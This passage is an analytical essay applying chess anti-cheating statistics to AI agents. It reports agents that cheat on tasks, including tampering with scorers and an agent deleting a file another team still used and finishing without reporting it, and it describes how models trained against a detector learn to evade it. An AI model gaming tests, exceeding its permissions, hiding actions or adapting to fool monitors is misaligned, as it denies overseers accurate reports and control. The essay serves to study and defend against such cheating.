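For the base rate of cheating, they use former world champion Viswanathan Anand's estimate of one in 10,000. They assume that a cheat would certainly produce the streak. The odds that Nakamura was innocent are then 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

This result depends heavily on Anand's estimate. Anand was talking about online chess, but Regan uses the same figure for in-person games. Maharaj and colleagues also try a rate of one in 500 and get 93.5%. The same formula gives only 58% with Regan's online rate of one in 50.

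That low figure should not count against Nakamura, because the formula assumes that a cheat would certainly score 45.5 out of 46. If a cheat had only a 10% chance of doing so, the 58% would rise to 93%. The formula also errs in his favor by treating his expected score of 0.892 per game as his chance of winning. An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so his chance of winning each game outright was somewhat lower, unless, as Maharaj and colleagues suggest, ratings understate his advantage in games that players can win on time.

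The other unfairness, selecting which games to analyse, is more important. Nakamura objected that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject this defence by appealing to the likelihood principle, under which the reason someone stopped collecting data does not affect the evidence the data provide. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited II* argues instead that a correct analysis needs all the games. This seems right, because the principle lets an analyst ignore why the data end where they do, but not leave out most of the data.

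As a rough calculation, 3,500 games contain about 76 separate blocks of 46. If Nakamura always had the same advantage over his opponents, he would be expected to produce about two such streaks honestly, with about an 89% chance of at least one. Putting 0.89 into the formula instead of 0.0286, with a base rate of one cheater in 50, gives a 97.8% chance of innocence, compared with 98% before anyone looked at the streak. The best streak in a long career of playing weaker opponents is therefore almost no evidence of cheating.

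Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, did the fuller analysis in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (2025). He used the results of every Chess.com game by seven top players to model the chances of wins and draws, and how far one game's result depends on the last. His first report, *Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (2024), had found that Nakamura's 46-game streak was well within expected levels. One reason, according to the University of Toronto's *The math behind the moves*, was that Nakamura's opponents were much weaker than he was. Kramnik criticised the report in a video, and Rosenthal answered him in an addendum a month later.

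Chess.com supplied the data, and it has an interest in showing that its games are clean. But when FIDE investigated Kramnik's conduct, Regan and another expert, Jeff Sonas, also considered Rosenthal's method sound. All the experts agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal human play, and Regan found no evidence of cheating in his Titled Tuesday games. Bayesian Spectacles concedes that Kramnik had identified several streaks, not just one, which is another reason to analyse the whole record.

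### What a flag on an AI agent is worth

The base rate of cheating also varies widely among AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

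An agent cheats on this test if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Suppose an evaluator screens these agents with the judge from Terminal Wrench, which caught 44% of cheating runs at a 5% false-positive rate when it saw only their actions. In 1,000 runs of each agent, the evaluator should get:

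| Agent | Cheating runs | Cheats flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 3.5 | 49.6 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41 | 18.0 | 48.0 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | 509 | 224.0 | 24.6 | 90% |

This is only an illustration, because it combines figures from different sets of tasks. Terminal Wrench's cheating runs came from older models that researchers had told to cheat, and the judge might do better or worse on Gray Swan's scenarios.

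Still, the differences in the last column come entirely from the base rates. A flag on Grok 4.7 is nearly as good as proof for many purposes, while about 14 out of 15 flags on GPT-6.2 Astra would be false alarms. But the evaluator could use those flags to decide which runs to read, because about one in 15 flagged runs would contain cheating, compared with one in 125 of all the model's runs.

The base rates are also uncertain. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 4.1% rate as Claude Fable 5.2, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Over that range, the share of correct flags rises from 10% to 43%.

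A rate measured on one set of tasks may be badly wrong for another, and even estimates for the same benchmark can differ widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three estimates for Cybench, a cybersecurity test. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined, and an earlier study called Meerkat found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks, audited every run, and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful ones. The three investigations covered different models and runs, and NIST's rate is a share of all logs, which will usually be lower than a share of successful runs. NIST also warns that its tool may have missed some cheating.

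Instructions can change the base rate too. In Kouremetis's experiment, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt included a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of failure. If those figures are the base rates, a flag from the same detector would be right 81% of the time without the warning and 45% of the time with it.

In ordinary use, the rate of cheating is probably closer to the low end. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Transluce found severe cases in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. If a company screened that many sessions with the same rate of cheating, and the test again caught 44% of cheating sessions and flagged 5% of honest ones, the company would get about 500 flags, and about 420 of them would be wrong.

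### Why FIDE's thresholds do not transfer

FIDE set one threshold for each of two settings, each with a single base rate. An evaluator of agents would need many more thresholds, because models cheat at different rates. If the detector still caught 44% of cheats, then for 99% of flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 220 for Grok 4.7, 1 in 5,300 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 1 in 28,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The real requirements are stricter, because raising a threshold also lowers the detection rate.

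The right level of confidence may also differ. Regan prefers 99.5% for chess, where a mistake can ruin someone's career. A false alarm about one run may take an evaluator only a few minutes of reading, but publicly disqualifying a model would require much more certainty.

Even if an evaluator knew which false-positive rate to aim for, it would be hard to show that a detector achieved it. Suppose the detector flags none of n independent honest runs. If its true false-positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance satisfies

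(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A perfect record on 100 runs therefore shows only that the false-positive rate is probably below 3%.

FIDE's threshold for in-person games is based on a rate of one in 3.5 million. Confirming that rate directly would take about 10 million honest runs without a flag. At one dollar a run, this would cost $10 million, and many agent runs cost far more than a dollar. Terminal Wrench has 2,352 honest runs. If a detector flagged none of them, its false-positive rate would probably be below about 1 in 780. That bound would be low enough for Grok 4.7 but far too high for GPT-6.2 Astra.

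FIDE's rate is an extrapolation from a bell curve, which is a reasonable assumption for a total over many chess moves. There is no similar reason to expect a bell curve from a language model's suspicion scores, which run from 0 to 1 and can bunch up at either end.

The evaluator also has to know that the runs are honest. If a few of them contain cheating that nobody noticed, a detector that correctly flags those runs will appear to be making mistakes.

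### Ten thousand runs that count as a hundred

The 3/n rule requires independent runs, and runs of the same model are not independent. In his talk, Regan illustrates the danger of assuming independence with the example of 100 homes flooding at once, which is almost impossible if they are scattered across a country, but one storm can flood them all if they stand together. Chess moves within a game depend on each other only slightly, so a small adjustment to the z-score is enough.

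Every run of an AI model uses the same parameters, so an innocent habit can appear in thousands of runs. Suppose a model always reads the test files before it starts programming, and the detector treats this as suspicious. The detector might then flag almost every honest run of that model and almost no honest runs of another model. An average false-positive rate of 5% across several models could hide this difference.

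Repeating the same tasks can also make the upper limit on the false-alarm rate look too low. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times on each of 100 tasks and sees no false alarms. If all 10,000 runs were independent, the upper limit would be 0.03%. But if each task either always triggers a false alarm or never does, the runs amount to only 100 independent observations, and the limit is 3%.

Most cases will fall between these extremes. To estimate how many independent runs the data are worth, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, so the 10,000 runs are worth about 480 independent ones, and the limit is about 0.6%. Adding tasks would lower the limit much more than adding repetitions. But even with 10 million runs, each on a different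 task, we would learn little about how the next model behaves.

### Estimating a rate without judging any run

Someone who evaluates an AI agent often needs to know only how frequently it cheats, whereas a chess federation has to decide whether a particular person cheated. The evaluator can estimate that frequency even if most individual flags are wrong. Jacob and Levitt similarly estimated how many Chicago classes had cheated by subtracting the ordinary rate of vanishing test-score gains.

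Let q be the share of all runs that the detector flags. This is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

q = b·d + (1 − b)·f

Rearranging gives the cheating rate:

b = (q − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose the detector flags 8% of an agent's runs, with d = 44% and f = 5% as before. The estimate is

(0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.44 − 0.05) = 0.077

so the agent cheats in about 7.7% of its runs. By Bayes' rule, only 42% of the flags are right, and the estimate does not reveal which ones. Its closeness to the 8% flag rate is a coincidence. At a flag rate of 5%, the estimated cheating rate would be zero.

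The estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate:

| True false-positive rate | Estimated cheating rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 12.2% |
| 4% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 7.7% |
| 6% | 5.3% |
| 7% | 2.7% |
| 8% | 0% |

An error of one percentage point in f therefore changes the estimate by more than two points. Errors in the detection rate, d, matter less. If d were 40% instead of 44%, the estimate would rise only to 8.6%.

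More runs reduce random error, but they do not correct a wrong value of f. The margin of error on the 7.7% is about 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 independent runs and about 1.4 with 10,000. If f is really 7%, the extra runs make the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate.

False positives are a particular problem when an agent rarely cheats. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, the detector would flag 5.3% of runs, compared with 5.0% if the agent never cheated. An evaluator would need about 20,000 independent runs to tell these rates apart, and would have to know the false-positive rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

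One solution is to have people check every flag and discard the false alarms. This reduces the false-positive rate to zero, so the formula becomes the share of runs confirmed as cheating divided by d, the share of cheats the detector catches. If reviewers confirm cheating in 3% of runs and the detector catches 44% of cheats, the true rate is about 6.8%. NIST's reviewers checked every successful case included in its figures, but NIST does not adjust those figures for missed cheating.

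UK AISI repeatedly revised its automated monitor to reduce false alarms, and tested it on known cheating to estimate how much it missed. It treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds, which is correct only if the remaining false alarms are fewer than the missed cheats. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. If an agent cheats in 4.1% of runs, the monitor would miss cheating in 0.4% of all runs and raise false alarms in almost 1%, so the measured rate would be too high.

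An evaluator can also measure the false-positive rate on the agent itself, by running it on the same tasks with the known loopholes closed. If the detector flags 8% of runs with the loopholes open and 5% with them closed, the 5% includes false alarms caused by the agent's innocent habits. With 1,000 independent runs in each condition, the margin of error on the 7.7% is still about 5 percentage points. The comparison also requires that closing the loopholes not change the agent's honest behaviour. An agent that searches longer after it finds a file missing, for example, may set off more false alarms.

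## Whether a cheat that adapts can stay below the threshold

A detection rate describes the cheats it was measured on, and cheats can change their behavior. A chess player who knows that FIDE computes z-scores may take help less often. A model that loses reward whenever a detector flags it may learn to cheat only in ways the detector misses. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much cheating a test can miss.

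### How much help a record can hide

Suppose a player makes n relevant moves and would honestly match the engine on each with probability p. The expected number of matches is np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). If the player takes the engine's move on k occasions, all k of those moves match. But kp of them would have matched anyway, so the help adds only k(1 − p) matches. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

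rise in z = k(1 − p) ÷ √(np(1 − p)) = k × √((1 − p) ÷ (np))

With p = 0.55, a rise of 2.5 requires:

| Relevant moves | Assisted moves | Share assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 44 | 17.5% |
| 2,500 | 138 | 5.5% |
| 25,000 | 437 | 1.7% |

A nine-round tournament yields roughly 250 relevant moves, and collecting 25,000 would take around 900 games. The number of assisted moves needed to reach a given z-score grows with the square root of the record's length, so a test can detect a smaller share of assisted moves in a longer record. A long record will therefore expose a player who regularly takes a little help, but one who takes help on only a handful of moves in a single tournament may never stand out.

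A rise of 2.5 would bring a typical player to FIDE's threshold for supporting evidence, but about half of such cheats would still fall below it by chance. The player would need help on about 63 of 250 moves to have a nine in ten chance of reaching 2.5, and on 87, more than a third, to reach 5.00 on average.

The formula assumes that moves are independent and equally hard to match, that every assisted move matches the engine's first choice, and that the help doesn't affect the player's other moves. It also assumes that p is exactly right.

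Assuming that all moves are equally difficult makes the test look weaker than it is. Regan's model gives more weight to moves that an honest player would seldom find. If honest players would find the assisted moves only 20% of the time, each one adds 0.8 matches instead of 0.45, and about 25 in 250 are enough for a rise of 2.5. This may explain why Regan told TIME that he can generally catch someone who cheats three times a game over nine games. Those 27 moves produce a rise of only 1.5 under the simple formula, but 2.7 if they are that hard to find.

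Regan also told TIME that he will discover any pattern of cheating in the long run, however occasional. That depends on how accurate the expected match rate is, because errors in it matter more in large samples. The 437 assisted moves in 25,000 raise the match rate only from 55% to 55.8%, so an error of one percentage point in the expected rate could hide them. An evaluator who allows for an error of that size cannot detect help on up to about 2% of moves (0.01 ÷ 0.45), even with more games.

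### The square-root law

Engineers have found the same pattern in studying how much someone can transmit without a listener noticing any transmission. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012), Alice sends a message to Bob while Willie monitors a noisy channel. Willie raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a real transmission with probability β. If he merely guessed, α + β would equal 1.

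The paper proves that Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel while keeping α + β as close to 1 as she likes, provided she knows a minimum level for Willie's noise. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then for large enough n either Willie detects her almost without error or Bob can't read the message reliably. The number of hidden bits per use is therefore at most proportional to 1/√n, which tends to zero as n grows.

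That theorem concerns continuous signals. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves a similar law for channels with discrete symbols, which are closer to a list of matches and non-matches. The law applies only when no mixture of Alice's signals looks exactly like silence to the listener. If such a mixture exists, Alice can use it and the listener cannot detect her from statistics.

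The law also depends on Willie knowing how noisy his channel is. If he is unsure, Alice can keep up a positive hidden rate, according to *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017). Similarly, if the baseline in chess is uncertain, a fixed share of help can stay hidden however long the record is.

The comparison is imperfect because every bit Alice sends counts the same, while one chess move can decide a game and twenty others can make no difference. The square-root law limits how much help a player can hide, but it is little use for estimating how much the player gains from that help.

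### What a few assisted moves are worth

Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, measured how much cheating helps in games between two equally strong chess programs. A much stronger program watched the game and could replace a limited number of White's moves. White scored 0.51 per game without help, and 0.67, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.91 with one, two, three and four replacements at well-chosen moments. A score of 0.85 against an equal opponent corresponds to a gain of about 300 Elo points. Three replacements at random moments raised the score only to 0.55, so nearly all of the gain came from the timing.

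People probably gain less from cheating than programs do, because cheating can distract a person but not a program. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, studied this with his student Jordan von Hippel, whose *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* describes the experiment. Eight players rated 1700 to 2300 played a 56-game online tournament without knowing who their opponents were. Before each game, the researchers told some players that they would be cheats. At moments the researchers judged critical, they sent those players suggestions from Stockfish, which the players could ignore.

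Afterwards, players could accuse their opponents of cheating. A correct accusation earned the accuser one point, and a false one lost them a point. A cheat who was correctly accused lost 1.5 points. Prize money depended on the final total, so everyone had a reason to catch cheats and to avoid being caught.

Smerdon said 69% of the accusations were correct, according to PedroPinhata's summary of an interview with him, *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. He compared this with 50% for guessing, though the right comparison is the share of players who were assigned to cheat. Players were no more likely to accuse opponents who played more engine moves. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made.

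The helped players played better overall, but worse than usual on the moves they chose themselves. Smerdon attributed this decline to distraction and some guilt. The decline reduces the benefit of cheating and makes cheating harder to detect in a total over all moves. Suppose a player gets help on 44 of 250 moves, and the match rate on the other 206 drops from 55% to 52%. Cheating then raises z by 1.7 instead of 2.5.

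The researchers next showed games from the tournament to more than 10,000 people in an online survey. Each person saw seven games, with the players' approximate ratings, a graph of the engine's evaluation and the time spent on each move. The average success rate was about 54%, and 58% among people with more than ten years' experience. Forty-five people judged all seven games correctly. If 10,000 people had guessed at random, about 78 would have done so, which suggests these 45 may have been lucky, although some participants may not have finished the survey, which would lower the number expected from guessing.

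Regan listed the experiment among the demonstrations for a 2024 talk. However, its published results measure human judgement, and a z-score could do better or worse on the same games. The results are mainly a reason to be cautious about a strong player's impression that an opponent cheated.

*Computer move?*, published by the consultancy Oxera after the Niemann dispute, argues that the right threshold for the statistical test depends on how cheats behave. Oxera assumed a threshold of 4.5. If most cheats take help constantly, most players who reach that score will be cheats. If most take help selectively, their scores will overlap with those of honest players, and a larger share of the few who reach 4.5 will be honest players having an exceptional tournament. Oxera concludes that the test is poorly suited to showing whether a top player occasionally consults an engine. The Shevchenko case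 fits that conclusion, because a phone was found but the moves looked normal.

Oxera also cites a study by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro of 120,000 games from before 2005, when cheating with an engine was close to impossible. Regan's method would have made at least 92 players look suspicious. Even if we count each side of each game as a separate performance, a threshold of 4.5 should produce about one false flag. Either honest play varies more than the model allows, or the study used a much lower threshold, which Oxera does not report.

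A more sophisticated detector may not help much. Oxera describes a neural network trained on 5,000 games from Lichess that classified only 52–57% of new games correctly. Its training labels were poor because the researchers had to assume that a banned player had cheated on every move.

### What the totals can show about an agent

The same formula applies to an AI agent's success rate. Suppose an agent would honestly pass 55% of its tasks and always passes when it cheats. At Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's tests, the z-score would reach 2.5 only after about 4,500 independent runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, it would take about 120,000 runs, and the evaluator would have to know the honest pass rate almost exactly.

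An evaluator who has only the checker's verdicts, and no baseline, can learn nothing about cheating from them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this by comparing a case where every answer the checker accepted is correct with a case where some of them are wrong. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any monitor that uses only those verdicts will raise the alarm equally often in each, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. To do better, the evaluator needs other information, such as hidden tests, the honest pass rate or the action record.

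The action record can show that a single run cheated, because one command that copies an answer file may be enough evidence. But a detector that depends on one command fails if that command is missing. Belenky and colleagues measured this effect with the small encoder they trained on the Terminal Wrench runs. On 223 cheating runs and 219 ordinary honest ones, the encoder caught 91% of the cheating at a 5% false-positive rate. When they deleted the most telling action from each record, it caught 64%. Deleting a random action made almost no difference to its AUC.

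They also had another model reword the agents' prose in neutral technical language in 30 cheating runs that the encoder had caught, leaving every command unchanged. The encoder still caught 23. With so few runs, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%.

The two tests show how the encoder handles incomplete or bland records, which is a good reason to keep logs where the agent cannot alter them. Neither test involved an agent adapting to the detector, and an agent that has learned to evade a detector during training is a harder test.

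### Why training against a statistic spoils it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn the most reward more likely. To discourage cheating, a developer can reduce the reward whenever a detector flags an attempt. This favours honest attempts and undetected cheating equally.

Suppose a model cheats in 400 of 1,000 attempts and the detector flags 90% of the cheating attempts. If training eliminated all the flagged cheating and changed nothing else, 40 cheating attempts would remain and the detector would miss all of them. Its detection rate would have fallen from 90% to zero, although nobody had altered it. If those 40 attempts received more reward than honest ones, further training would make that kind of cheating more common. The developer would see flags fall to zero, just as if the model had become honest. *A Near-Zero Monitor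 Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) is named for this problem.

Earlier work had shown that models can learn to evade monitors that read their reasoning. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with a model that wrote no reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. A much larger language model judged each answer, and suspicious answers lost reward. Most training runs still ended in cheating, because the model learned to present the same cheating in forms that the judge accepted.

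For comparison, the researchers built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 90% accuracy, and even at 70%, these suppressed cheating as well as or better than real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training. The artificial detectors' mistakes were random, so the model had no pattern to learn.

The rewards show why this matters. An answer earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag cost 3. The model could honestly solve about 35% of the problems. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are:

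cheating: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty is the better strategy, and random errors by the detector don't change that. But if the model finds a kind of cheating that the detector catches less than 75% of the time, cheating becomes the better strategy, even if the detector is excellent on everything else.

Whether a cheat that adapts can stay below the threshold depends heavily on what the detector measures. In *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks in which it could edit the tests and was prompted to make them pass by any means necessary. Without a penalty, 82–91% of its passing solutions involved cheating. One detector used only the words in the code. When the researchers used it as a penalty, its AUC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, which means it usually scored cheating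 solutions as less suspicious than honest ones. By then, cheating had returned, and 46% of the passing solutions in training involved it.

Another detector used 22 features of the final files, covering the structure of the code and the inputs and outputs written into it. It kept an AUC of 0.98 over the same 240 training steps, and only 1.2% of passing solutions were cheats. The model could freely change its wording, but cheating without leaving a trace in the structure of the files was apparently much harder. When the penalty used just seven of the 22 features, cheating had already reached 10.5% after 120 steps.

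A detector is safest when it checks for the forbidden act itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can cheat only by editing a file, and comparing the files always reveals an edit. A penalty for editing reduced cheating while the model kept improving at the real task. The effect carried over to other programming tests, where a larger penalty cut the cheating rate from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. But few real tasks have only one way to cheat, and a penalty for editing files doesn't apply when a model gives a memorised answer.

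### What defenders can do, and what it costs

Pooling results over time is the countermeasure that follows most directly from the square-root law. It requires little beyond waiting, but it is only as reliable as the baseline, and Regan's validation trials mostly used small sets of games. With an AI agent, the developer may also replace the model before its record is long enough.

A developer can also keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the result. Two of the experiments tested this. When Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. The judges were all language models given the same prompt, and they shared many weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues held back a detector that reads the model's internal activity. It still flagged 96% of the cheating solutions after the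 model had learned to defeat the word-based detector. A held-out detector is therefore most useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence from the detector used in training. Jiang and colleagues' held-out detector requires access to the model's internals, which a customer or competition organiser would not have.

A developer who keeps a detector out of training can't use it to discourage cheating directly. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) propose using it to choose a training plan instead. Their simulator learns from a few smaller training runs to predict when detectable cheating is likely to take over under plans that nobody has tried. By reordering the same training material, they found plans that ran 96.6% longer without cheating. Choosing plans this way still favours those whose cheating the detector misses, but this pressure should be much weaker than if the model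 were trained against the detector, because a developer compares far fewer plans than a model makes attempts.

Random audits avoid the threshold altogether. If an evaluator picks runs by lottery and reads them closely, a run with a low suspicion score is as likely to be picked as any other. Suppose the evaluator reads 5% of 1,000 runs and always recognises cheating when reading it. If the agent cheated in 50 of the runs, the chance of finding at least one is

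1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

If it cheated in 8 runs, the chance is only 34%, and the evaluator has to read 50 runs to get it. None of these experiments tested random audits against a cheat that adapts, so the case for them rests mostly on arithmetic. It also assumes that close reading reveals the cheating, and *BenchShield*'s results show that it may not.

The last reply is to combine different kinds of evidence, so that a cheat has to look normal in several respects at once. Regan's formula turns two independent z-scores of 3.5 into 4.95. If the two scores are correlated, with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

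z = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √(2 + 2ρ)

and with ρ = 0.5 the combined score is only 4.04, below FIDE's online threshold.

The measured benefit of combining detectors varies just as much. Belenky and colleagues' two encoders mostly caught the same runs, so combining them gained very little. Jiang and colleagues combined their readings of the model's internal activity with the 22 file features and caught 99% of cheating at a 1% false-positive rate. The AUC was 0.985 for the file features alone, 0.987 for the best internal reading, and 0.997 for the two together. The model in that test had not been trained against the combined detector. The training experiments used the parts only as separate penalties, so we don't know how long the combined detector would keep working against a model trained to avoid it.
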